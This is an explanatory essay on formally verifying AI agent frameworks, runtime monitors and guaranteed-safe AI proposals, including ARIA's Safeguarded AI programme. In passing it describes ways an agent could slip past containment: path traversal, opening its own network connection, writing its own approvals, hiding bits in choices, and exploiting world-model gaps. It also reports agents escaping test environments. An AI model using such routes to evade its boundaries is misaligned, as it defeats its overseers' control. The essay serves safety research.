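The rule "this agent may read files only inside its workspace" can be enforced and checked without physical measurements, because it concerns requests that pass through software, and people wrote both the software and the rule. An engineer who wants to prove that a train stops in time, by contrast, has to measure how strongly its brakes work.

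An agent based on a language model acts through an agentic framework, a program that runs the model in a loop and turns its text into tool calls, file operations or network requests. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove safety properties of the framework, not of the model. They call a property boundary-enforceable if it depends only on the action the model requests, including its arguments, the event the framework then causes, and the state of the system. Such events include sending data to an unlisted address, deleting files and transferring money. Truthfulness and the absence of deception or manipulation are not boundary-enforceable, because checking them requires interpreting the model's words.

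Like a control envelope, a boundary policy defines which actions are allowed and lets the agent choose among them. But an envelope's limits are derived from equations about the environment, which may be wrong, while designers write a boundary policy's limits directly. The fallback action is also simpler, because a file is still there after a framework refuses to delete it, whereas a car that ignores every command keeps rolling. A framework that refuses every action satisfies any policy about what must never happen, so such a policy doesn't guarantee that the agent can do its job.

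### The proof about PocketFlow

PocketFlow is an open-source framework of about 100 lines. Users describe a task as a graph of steps, and after each step the main loop follows the edge whose label matches the action that step produced. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar loop. The interface that Moon and Varshney verified has four kinds of action. Their policy permits the agent to read only files under a workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

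The proof is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represents the AI as a method without a body. The method's declaration specifies only that it returns a value of type Action, so the proof has to work for every value of that type. Verification researchers call this "havoc". The tank controller's choice of flow worked the same way, except that a test discarded the forbidden flows. PocketFlow's model includes forbidden requests, so the framework itself has to reject them.

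The guarantee does not depend on the model's ability, because the proof covers every sequence of actions issued through the framework, including any that a more capable model might plan. Moon and Varshney rank this guarantee above those from alignment training or monitoring, which depend on how the model behaves. Their ranking applies only to harms that a boundary policy can express, and training also addresses other harms.

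The policy is a condition on single steps:

Π(s, a, e, s′)

Here s is the state before the step, a is the requested action, e is the event the framework causes, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the agent asks to read a file outside the workspace, e has to be an event with no external effect.

The proof connects two state machines. The abstract one defines safe behaviour at the boundary, and the operational one describes what the framework's loop does. Dafny first proves that every step of the abstract machine satisfies the policy, whatever actions arrive. It then proves a refinement, which has three conditions:

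- The two machines start in matching states.
- From matching states, for every step the operational machine can take, the abstract machine has a step with the same action and a matching event, and the new states match again.
- If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the operational step satisfies the operational one.

For any run of the operational machine, one can construct a run of the abstract machine with the same actions by applying the second condition at each step. Every step of that abstract run is safe, so by the third condition every step of the original run is safe too. Dafny then compiles an executable version of the verified loop into Python.

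The theorem only requires every recorded file path to start with the path of the workspace folder. Suppose that folder is /work and the agent asks for /work/../secrets/key. This path starts with /work, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads outside the workspace. Unless other code resolves the dots before the check, the framework can read the secret key without violating the theorem. Even a rule about an artificial interface can therefore depend on a small world model, in this case of how a file system interprets paths.

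### Keeping the specification independent of the code

Language models wrote most of the specification and proof. Moon and Varshney built a seven-phase pipeline in PocketFlow, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code and Claude Opus 4.7 does the reasoning and writing. Dafny rejects faulty proofs, but it doesn't check whether the specification requires the right behavior. A language model that reads the code first might write a specification that only describes what the code already does. If the framework mistakenly skipped the path check for temporary files, such a specification would allow the agent to read any temporary file, and the proof would still succeed.

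The pipeline therefore gives the step that writes the safety property only a description of the interfaces and a template for the property, not the implementation. Later steps can read the code but cannot weaken the property, and when a proof fails, the repair step may edit only the proof file.

Each specification must also pass three tests, which Moon and Varshney call gates. First, it has to parse and type-check within 30 seconds. Second, the pipeline reduces the proof to a trivial invariant and empty lemmas, and Dafny has to reject the result. If Dafny accepted it, that would show that the specification demands almost nothing. Third, a language model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof file, and Dafny has to reject the altered file.

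Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two programs, with and without the restriction on reading the code. Every specification passed the gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the program. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

One of the four runs nevertheless produced a vacuous guarantee. The program retrieved documents from an approved list, but the template had fields only for file paths and tool calls. When the language model could not read the code, it used the tool fields to represent documents, so the proof established that every retrieved document was on the list. When it could read the code, it left the field empty because the program made no tool calls of this kind. "Every recorded tool call is approved" was then true because no calls were ever recorded, and the proof placed no restriction on documents. This specification passed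 all three gates. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each field in the safety property can be non-empty in some reachable state.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines the same problem in Dafny code generated by language models. It proposes a quick test, which a method passes if at least one of its postconditions refers to a predicate or function from the specification. A method can pass by referring to a predicate called "Safe" that is defined as "true", so someone still has to read the definitions.

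### No payment without a recorded approval

Moon and Varshney list irreversible financial actions among the effects that a boundary can control, although PocketFlow's policy contains no rule about payments. Such a rule might work as follows. The framework stores a set A of approvals, each with a unique number k, a payee p and an amount m, and a set U of the numbers already used. The agent can request a payment, and the policy is

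if e = transfer(k, p, m), then (k, p, m) ∈ A, k ∉ U and U′ = U ∪ {k}

where U′ is the set of used numbers after the step. A second rule forbids the agent's actions from changing A.

Suppose a manager records approval number 17, for a payment of 400 dollars to Acme. If the agent requests 4,000 dollars under this number, the framework rejects the request. A request for 400 dollars goes through and uses up the approval, so a repeat request fails. Since each approval permits one transfer of the stated amount, the total paid cannot exceed the total approved. The proof is a short induction that requires no facts about Acme, the bank or the agent.

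The approved payment may still do harm. Acme's invoice could be forged, the account could belong to a thief, or the agent could have persuaded the manager to approve the payment with a misleading summary. The policy holds in all these cases because it tests only whether an approval exists. A rule against harmful payments would have to define "harmful", and applying it would require the kind of world model the boundary policy was meant to avoid, one that covers suppliers, prices and people's intentions.

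The policy also depends on what counts as a payment and who can approve one. If the agent has a shopping tool, it can buy gift cards without causing a "transfer" event. If it has a general database tool, it might add its own approval to A. The second rule forbids this only if the model represents the database command as a change to A.

Lost messages cause another difficulty. Suppose the bank transfers the 400 dollars but its confirmation never arrives. If the framework marks an approval as used only after confirmation, the agent can request the payment again, and Acme receives 800 dollars. If the framework marks it before the transfer, a payment that fails needs a new approval. Designers can choose the second, more cautious order, but they have to know that confirmations can get lost.

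The guarantee is stronger when the interface is narrower. If the interface offers only a few specific actions, a policy can restrict each one. Moon and Varshney warn that an interface with a general command, such as one that runs any shell script, reduces the guarantee to whatever that command allows.

### What has to hold outside the proof

The theorem is about events in a model, and applying it to a running agent requires several assumptions. The table applies Moon and Varshney's list to the payment example.

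| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The policy expresses what people want | A manager approves a forged invoice |
| Every external effect passes through the verified interface | The agent opens its own network connection to the bank |
| The code that turns the model's text into actions only produces actions | The parser runs part of the text as a program |
| Dafny's verifier and compiler are correct | The compiled Python omits a check |
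| Python, the operating system and the hardware behave as expected | A flaw in the operating system lets the agent rewrite the list of approvals |

Moon and Varshney call the second assumption "effect exclusivity". Containment assumptions like this one can fail in practice. In 2026, AI agents left test environments that their developers believed were isolated.

In the physical examples, a wider safety margin could absorb a small error in the model, but software often has no equivalent. One unlisted connection to the bank could let the agent transfer any amount, however strict the rules are for the listed connection. Engineers can look for such gaps during operation by comparing the framework's record with an independent one, such as the bank's, though this detects a transfer only after the money has left the account. A transfer that appears only in the bank's record shows that some effect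 bypassed the interface, much as a failed model monitor shows that the plant model no longer fits.

The proof also leaves out timing and parallel operations. If two copies of the loop look up approval 17 at the same moment, both may find it unused and both may pay. Errors that depend on the order of parallel operations are called race conditions, and real agent software contains them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The work led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus add that finding bugs this way does not establish that the code is correct.

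Below the framework, operators usually run agents in a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what a program can reach. Moon and Varshney recommend using the framework and sandbox together, so that the sandbox limits the damage if something bypasses the interface. But engineers audit and test sandboxes; they don't prove them correct. Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in April 2026, had let programs gain extra privileges for nearly a decade before anyone reported it.

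### Proofs about the code underneath

Recent proofs cover much more of this lower-level code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The properties came from existing fuzz tests of the kind used by Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which run a library on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them causes a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 such tests into theorems. Each states that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs, and the project took a few weeks.

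The proofs are about machine code, so they do not rely on the compiler. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives their total length as about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

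These theorems also depend on a world model, which is a description of the computer. It assumes a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, Linux system calls that behave as described, and a single-threaded program that contains all its library code. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load the standard C library separately. The property is also limited, because a library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer, for example by reading "4.00" as 400. Other functions in the same library may also contain bugs that these tests never reach.

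Other projects have removed some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program, including glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Such proofs are much harder for x86 than for RISC-V. The text-comparison routine that glibc selected for x86 has 316 instructions, while the RISC-V version from a simpler library has 14. The theorem assumes one specific processor, a kernel that never refuses the program's requests for memory, and no interference from outside the program. It also allows the program to crash before its main part begins.

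Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove more than the absence of crashes. The agents proved security properties of the unmodified 64-bit ARM machine code of the library that implements the Signal messaging protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which define what security means and how the processor behaves. An error in those lines could make a valid proof misleading.

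Errors can also remain in code that a proof doesn't cover. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs need to run. A proof about the final machine code can avoid this gap if it covers the runtime's instructions as well as the program's.

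PocketFlow has no such chain of proofs beneath it. Its compiled loop needs a Python interpreter, which needs an operating system. In the Anthropic project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, on it. To extend PocketFlow's guarantee to these lower layers, someone would have to connect its proof to an interpreter like this one, and then to a verified operating system and processor. Even a complete chain would not cover physical hardware faults or external channels that the designers forgot.

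### When the interface is a screen

Some agents operate a phone or computer as a person does, by looking at screenshots and tapping. Their interface is narrow, since almost every action is a tap at some position. But the payment rule cannot be stated in terms of positions, because whether a tap transfers money depends on what an app displays there, and the app's maker may be dishonest.

*Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the problem can't be detected from the resulting screen alone. A login page is normal after a tap on "Sign in", but the same page after a tap on "View order" may be an attempt to steal a password. As with the stuck valve in the water tank, the problem is in the change from one state to the next.

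Their system, LGWM, is a neural network that receives the current screenshot and the agent's action and predicts the next screen. Its prediction is a list of numbers that represents the screen's content instead of an image. After the action, LGWM converts the actual screen into the same kind of list and computes

score = 1 − cos(ẑ, z)

where ẑ is the predicted list and z the observed one. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, so a score near zero means that the screen matches the prediction. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 1.85 million recorded transitions from phones and websites, without any labelled attacks.

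The main test used 222 login screens, each shown once after the action that led to it and once after an unrelated action. LGWM gave the wrong transition a higher score in 219 of the 222 pairs. The table compares it with other methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong transition scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Time per check (seconds) |
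|---|---|---|
| LGWM | 0.987 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, asked whether the transition is consistent | 0.995 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, asked the same | 0.988 | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, asked the same | 0.907 | 1.1 |
| gWorld-8B, which renders the next screen for another model to compare | 0.885 | 113, before the comparison |

Three people averaged 0.958 on a smaller set of 40 examples. LGWM is fast enough to check every action an agent takes.

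Like a model monitor, the LGWM check compares an observed change with the one a model predicts, but passing the check gives no formal guarantee. A low LGWM score shows only that the screen resembles what usually followed similar actions in the training data. An unfamiliar app may behave differently. An attacker might also design a screen that produces the expected numbers, and Zhang and colleagues have not measured how difficult that would be. Their test created wrong transitions by swapping in screens from other recordings, not by having attackers try to defeat the check.

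False alarms are a practical problem even without an attacker. Suppose that at a given threshold the check catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of normal transitions. If one transition in 10,000 is an attack, there will be about 500 false alarms for each attack it catches. A notification or a redesigned page can also produce a high score, and the score can't distinguish these harmless surprises from attacks. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on harmful and harmless mismatches, its AUC was 0.513, close to guessing. A small classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.953, although it was worse than the plain score at detecting wrong transitions (0.930).

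Like a model monitor, LGWM can check a transition only after it has happened. This is early enough for a fake login page, because the agent has not yet typed the password. But if tapping "View order" has confirmed a purchase, the money is already spent. A payment service that refuses any transfer without a recorded approval would block that purchase whatever the screen showed, provided the app has no other way to charge the account.

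## The dispute over verified world models for advanced AI

A rule about recorded approvals cannot rule out harmful payments. To rule those out, engineers would need a world model of everything the agent's actions affect, which for an advanced AI system could include people, markets and ecosystems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed building such models. Critics soon objected that the plan could not work outside a few well-understood domains.

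### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous system. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But that holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may drive more aggressively around the car once they get used to it. Better theory can achieve more than testing alone. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper understanding of structures later cut that rate to less than 0.4%.

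"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a system as "guaranteed safe" if three components together provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The world model describes every future effect of the system that matters for safety, and overapproximates those effects where possible. The specification states which risks are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

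Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade them on separate scales. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: a pool of human judges | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
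| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The safety proof for the water tank reaches level 9, with a specification at level 3. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another, because a level 9 proof about a black-box simulator applies only to the simulator.

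Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours, without estimating how likely each one is, and having a verifier check them all. The highway proof treats the driver in front this way. One system can also combine a precise model of its sensors with a much looser model of society.

Some proponents of verified world models expect some of the models to be wrong, so they add a runtime monitor that disables the AI system when it detects signs of an error in the model. Because switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, they also ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their self-driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and makes weaker assumptions about the road. Operators can also limit each approval to a fixed period, after which the system must be verified again or go into a safe mode.

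### Simplified models and starting points nobody can measure

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the world itself. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they had proved nothing about the descent itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. He concludes that we can hope at best for guarantees about "rough approximations" of an AI system's behaviour over short periods.

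Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the statement "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" may be true even if the model can't predict the exact temperature.

Dickson and Ammann disagree most concretely about viruses. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that proving a virus harmless would only require checking each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells, in patches about 100 nanometres in radius, and showing that no pair lets the virus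 in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as the verified robot avoided doorways that were clear.

The results on hybrid systems support Ammann's general point. The tank's proof holds for leaks of any size because the model permits them, and the robot's proof doesn't depend on predicting where pedestrians will go. But an overapproximation has to include every route to harm, and her virus model covers only one. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a human cell. A check of surface proteins would miss that. The difficulty is therefore knowing that the list of routes is complete, more than making the model precise.

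Dickson also objects that nobody can measure the starting conditions. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that only exact predictions require complete data. The example of the tank with an imprecise sensor supports her answer, because the tank's controller can plan for every level consistent with the reading.

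How long that works depends on how quickly the uncertainty grows. The tank's sensor error stays the same size, but in a chaotic system small differences grow. If a temperature is known to within 0.1 degrees and the uncertainty doubles every two days, it exceeds 100 degrees after 20 days, and the model's prediction is still true but too wide to be useful. Ammann accepts this limit and says the approach does not suit domains dominated by chaotic dynamics.

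His remark about short periods is weaker than it seems, because the tank's proof covers only one decision ahead at a time, yet its guarantee holds indefinitely. Ammann makes a similar case for short horizons, using the black-box Simplex design.

Slow harms are harder to handle this way. An AI system that sets fishing quotas might pass a check for each coming year while the fish stock falls below the level from which it can recover. To prevent this, the yearly check would need to include that level, which depends on how the ecosystem behaves over decades.

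### Whether the problem has only moved

In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software testing library Hypothesis, gave his own view, not his employer's. He first argued that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle.

This is true, but it does not affect the proposal much. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, explained in a comment on Ammann's reply that the proofs concern a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the world. The system submits a solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof before the solution can have any effect. Control envelopes already make neural networks safe in this way without analyzing their weights.

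Hatfield-Dodds's second and more serious argument is that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. With a world model, a specification and a verifier, he says, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues had already responded to this objection, arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

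Writing an assumption down allows a computer to test it during operation, although it does not make the assumption true, as Brian Cantwell Smith's example of the missing Moon shows. Mitsch and Platzer could derive the tank's monitor only because the model included an explicit description of how the water should behave. Nobody can derive such a check from an assumption that is implicit in a network's training data, so moving the problem into an explicit model has some value.

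Hatfield-Dodds answered Ammann in another comment. He complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the plan is feasible, but cite general AI systems that act everywhere to argue that it is important. He called the plan "vaporware" and said he would like to see a demonstration. He approved of runtime monitoring but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. Another commenter found "vaporware" unfair because the proposal was less than a year old.

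He is wrong about monitoring, at least for guarantees like those of ModelPlex, which apply only while the monitor's checks pass. But Ammann also claims too much when she writes that the fallback restores safety after a deviation, since no theorem establishes this without a bound on the deviation.

The complaint about domains is largely justified. Ammann herself excludes chatbots, because language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also excludes most problems that depend on the actions of individual people. She sees better prospects in electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, and argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses.

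Dickson also argued that AI can help with proofs but not much with modelling and specification, where the hardest work lies. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and produce surprising counterexamples, while people audit the result. Since then, progress has been faster on proofs than on modelling and specification. GPT-5 found proofs about hybrid systems, but it was given the models. The language models that wrote specifications for Moon and Varshney produced one that was vacuous.

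The other difficulty is that a customer cannot tell whether a proof describes the machine or online chatbot they are using. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show which program is running on which chip, but checking that a robot's brakes are still as strong as the proof assumes takes a physical measurement.

### The DNA synthesizer

Some of the disagreement disappears when the goal is narrower. An earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this as requiring proof of which DNA is safe for humans, and said that would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

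Omohundro replied that he had meant a different proof, which would show only that the machine makes nothing outside a list of permitted sequences written by a biosafety board. This proof requires a model of the machine and its attackers, but not of the human body. If attackers can reach the machine only through its network connection, a proof about the software may be enough. If they can open the case, the proof also has to cover the hardware and the physical attacks it can withstand.

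His version is structured like the rule that permits only approved payments. The proof can be strong because the board, not the verifier, decides what is safe. If the board lists a harmful sequence by mistake, or lists two harmless sequences that someone can join into a harmful one, the machine will make them and the theorem will still be true.

### From a car to an economy

The guarantee for a car depends on a short list of variables, such as positions and speeds, on bounds that come from mechanics, and on a fallback, which is to brake. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model of some systems by hand, including the world economy, and suggest that AI could learn or write one instead. A learned model would still need a short list of variables, bounds on them and a fallback, which are hard to find even for a single bank.

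Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers with £10,000 each, has lent out most of the money and keeps £10 million in cash. It can pay 1,000 customers who want all their money back on the same day. If each customer has a 5% chance of withdrawing everything on a given day, independently of the others, about 500 will do so, with a standard deviation of about 22. Reaching 1,000 would take a deviation of about 23 standard deviations, which is practically impossible.

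That calculation fails if customers hear a rumour that the bank is in trouble, because their decisions are then no longer independent. A model that allows every customer to withdraw at any time would include this case, but in that model no bank that lends out most of its deposits is safe. Ammann says that the approach suits human behaviour only where something like the law of large numbers makes it predictable, and rumours can make it unpredictable.

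An engineer could assume a deviation bound, such as at most 8% of customers withdrawing on any day. The width of a pipe can justify such a bound for the tank, but nothing comparable limits how many customers withdraw. Years of records with withdrawals below 8% would not establish the bound either.

The list of variables is also incomplete. Customers' beliefs about the bank matter more than almost anything in its accounts, and no sensor measures them. A monitor that compares withdrawals with the model's predictions will detect the panic only after it has begun. The delay is longer for a whole economy because statistical offices publish many of the main figures monthly or quarterly and later revise them.

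The bank can fall back on suspending withdrawals, which puts a software-enforced bound on how much cash can leave. However, customers who need their money suffer at once, and customers of other banks may take the news as a reason to withdraw theirs. A fallback that is safe in a model of one bank may therefore be dangerous in a model of several. Braking can also affect the cars behind, but engineers can add those cars to the model and state how they move.

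Bounds on social systems may still be possible. Parts of an economy have physical limits. A power station cannot exceed its capacity, and a warehouse cannot ship goods it doesn't have. A guarantee about these parts could work much like the guarantee for a train. But for a whole economy or society, nobody in this debate has stated a deviation bound, a sufficient set of observations or a fallback that would remain safe when the model fails.

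### An agent that looks for the gaps

If the world model is an overapproximation, the proof holds even when an agent inside the control envelope is hostile. This is the best argument for using formal methods against capable AI systems, and Omohundro makes a version of it when he warns that such systems will probably find and exploit every remaining vulnerability.

The argument also works in the other direction, because any gap in the model is one of those vulnerabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a model that may be wrong. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least

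(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, this gives 95% for 50 steps and 61% for 500. The formula is sound, but ε depends on which situations the agent enters. If a model of a large warehouse is wrong about one aisle in a thousand, a robot that picks aisles at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting the error at each step. An agent that benefits from the error can go to that aisle first and stay there, so for that agent ε is close to 1. Engineers therefore cannot estimate ε from an ordinary system and apply it to one that searches for errors in the model.

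A searching agent may also break a deviation bound that used to be true. Unlike rain, an agent with access to the pipes might deliberately widen them to exceed a limit of 0.2 litres per second. In social systems, an agent could also break a bound through ordinary conversation. One reader asked Ammann how anyone could overapproximate human psychology. Another suggested, half seriously, that people are safe from manipulation by messages shorter than N bits, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N.

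Dalrymple and colleagues argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated plans, as they do in the most worrying scenarios. This does not quite follow, because an agent needs good predictions only for the plan it has chosen, while a safety proof must establish limits on what happens under every plan it permits. The agent's knowledge may also take a form that people cannot audit.

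A more practical defence in Ammann's reply is to leave the agent as little choice as possible. If a specification allows 1,024 designs, an agent can hide 10 bits of information in its choice, perhaps as a message or a flaw. If the verifier also requires a proof that only one design qualifies, the agent can only submit that design or refuse, which conveys at most one bit.

Uniqueness prevents hidden messages, but it does not protect against errors in the world model. Suppose the task is to design the lightest mask that filters a given share of particles, and the model omits that one fibre weakens in damp air. If the lightest design uses that fibre, the agent must submit it, and the proof that it is the unique answer will be correct. This can happen even if the agent is not malicious, because optimizing in a faulty model favours designs that wrongly score well in it.

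Hatfield-Dodds points out that no proof can stop someone from asking a carefully restricted system which action to take next, putting the question in a loop and connecting the answers to a robot. A gatekeeper protects only those who use it, so the original plan also needed governments and companies to agree to use one.

### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to carry out these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It aimed to demonstrate AI systems that work under mathematical guarantees in business and safety-critical settings, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

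In November 2025, ARIA stopped an £18 million competition to fund specialised AI systems that would have used the programme's mathematical tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities without special funding. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. ARIA moved the money to the tools and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware, auditing groups of AI agents and handling less formal knowledge. ARIA said its "conviction in the vision" was unchanged.

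Dalrymple's leading candidate for a test case was a formally verified firewall. It would secure connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once ran over dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for applications in physical systems but let the first-round projects finish. According to its programme page, rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The demonstrations would have presented gatekeepers as a safer alternative to open access, which mattered less once access was open. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and has given £22 million to eight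 projects in that field.

These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of AI, not any finding that verified world models fail, so the change does not refute the proposal. But it postpones the test that critics had asked for. A successful second round might have shown how well a guarantee holds up in a complicated physical setting, which a verified firewall cannot show.

Cybersecurity avoids much of the difficulty with the bank. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, describes the attack surface as "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable", since an attacker can only send bits to a machine that people designed. This holds because the call excludes attacks that deceive staff or exploit wrong settings, compromised suppliers or physical leaks of information. By its estimate, the remaining attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of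 cybercrime.

Even here, the call warns that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit a real attack, and a trusted component may fail. The work therefore runs in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, independent attackers spend one week trying to break it, and the last week is for review. The attackers look for errors in the assumptions, which the proof checker does not test.

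Ammann still plans to give physical systems a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup. For climate, epidemics and the economy, she suggests in her thesis that the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". Smith had used a term close to "consistency" in 1985 to describe what proofs establish. Checking an epidemic model for consistency would help scientists find contradictions among their assumptions, but a consistent model could still be wrong about the epidemic.

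### Dalrymple's later view

Dalrymple handed the directorship to Ammann in 2026 and became a technical adviser to the programme. In a podcast interview that year, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he said that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 had assumed international coordination on using AI safely. "I don't think that's feasible anymore", he said, citing as one reason a Chinese project to make advanced chip-making equipment, which weakens the case for a joint slowdown. When asked, he said the plan was still technically feasible, and that he had meant "politically and like game theoretically feasible".

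He still describes the method as putting unsafe AI in a container, "kind of like uranium", and taking out only results that come with proofs. The container would give the AI problems with a unique answer, using perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers to rule out every alternative. He estimates that such tasks produce 5% to 12% of GDP. He thinks the container itself is the easy part, even though AI systems escaped from test environments that year.

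The world model would be a set of scientific statements from which a computer could prove things. He said it is "not a simulator". It might support a proof that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%, but it would not forecast the weather in 15 years. He expects the proofs to be too complicated for anyone to follow, but their assumptions to be simple enough for thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists to audit, because successful scientific theories tend to be simple. Such simple assumptions are plausible for power grids and aircraft, whose physics is well established. They are less plausible for the bank, because no equally simple and reliable theory describes how people react to a rumour.

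At the time of the interview, he described the modelling work as "all theory for now", with useful tools due at the end of 2027. He thinks this is too late to prevent dangerous AI systems. Instead, he expects many well-behaved AI systems to use the tools to prove things to each other and form a coalition against the others.

He puts the risk of catastrophe below 5%, down from above 70% in 2022. The change comes mostly from talking with recent models, which he has come to regard as wise, and he admits that he "can't even transfer the evidence" to anyone else. His optimism is a judgement about the character of AI systems, and even if it is correct, a world model with a missing variable would still be wrong.
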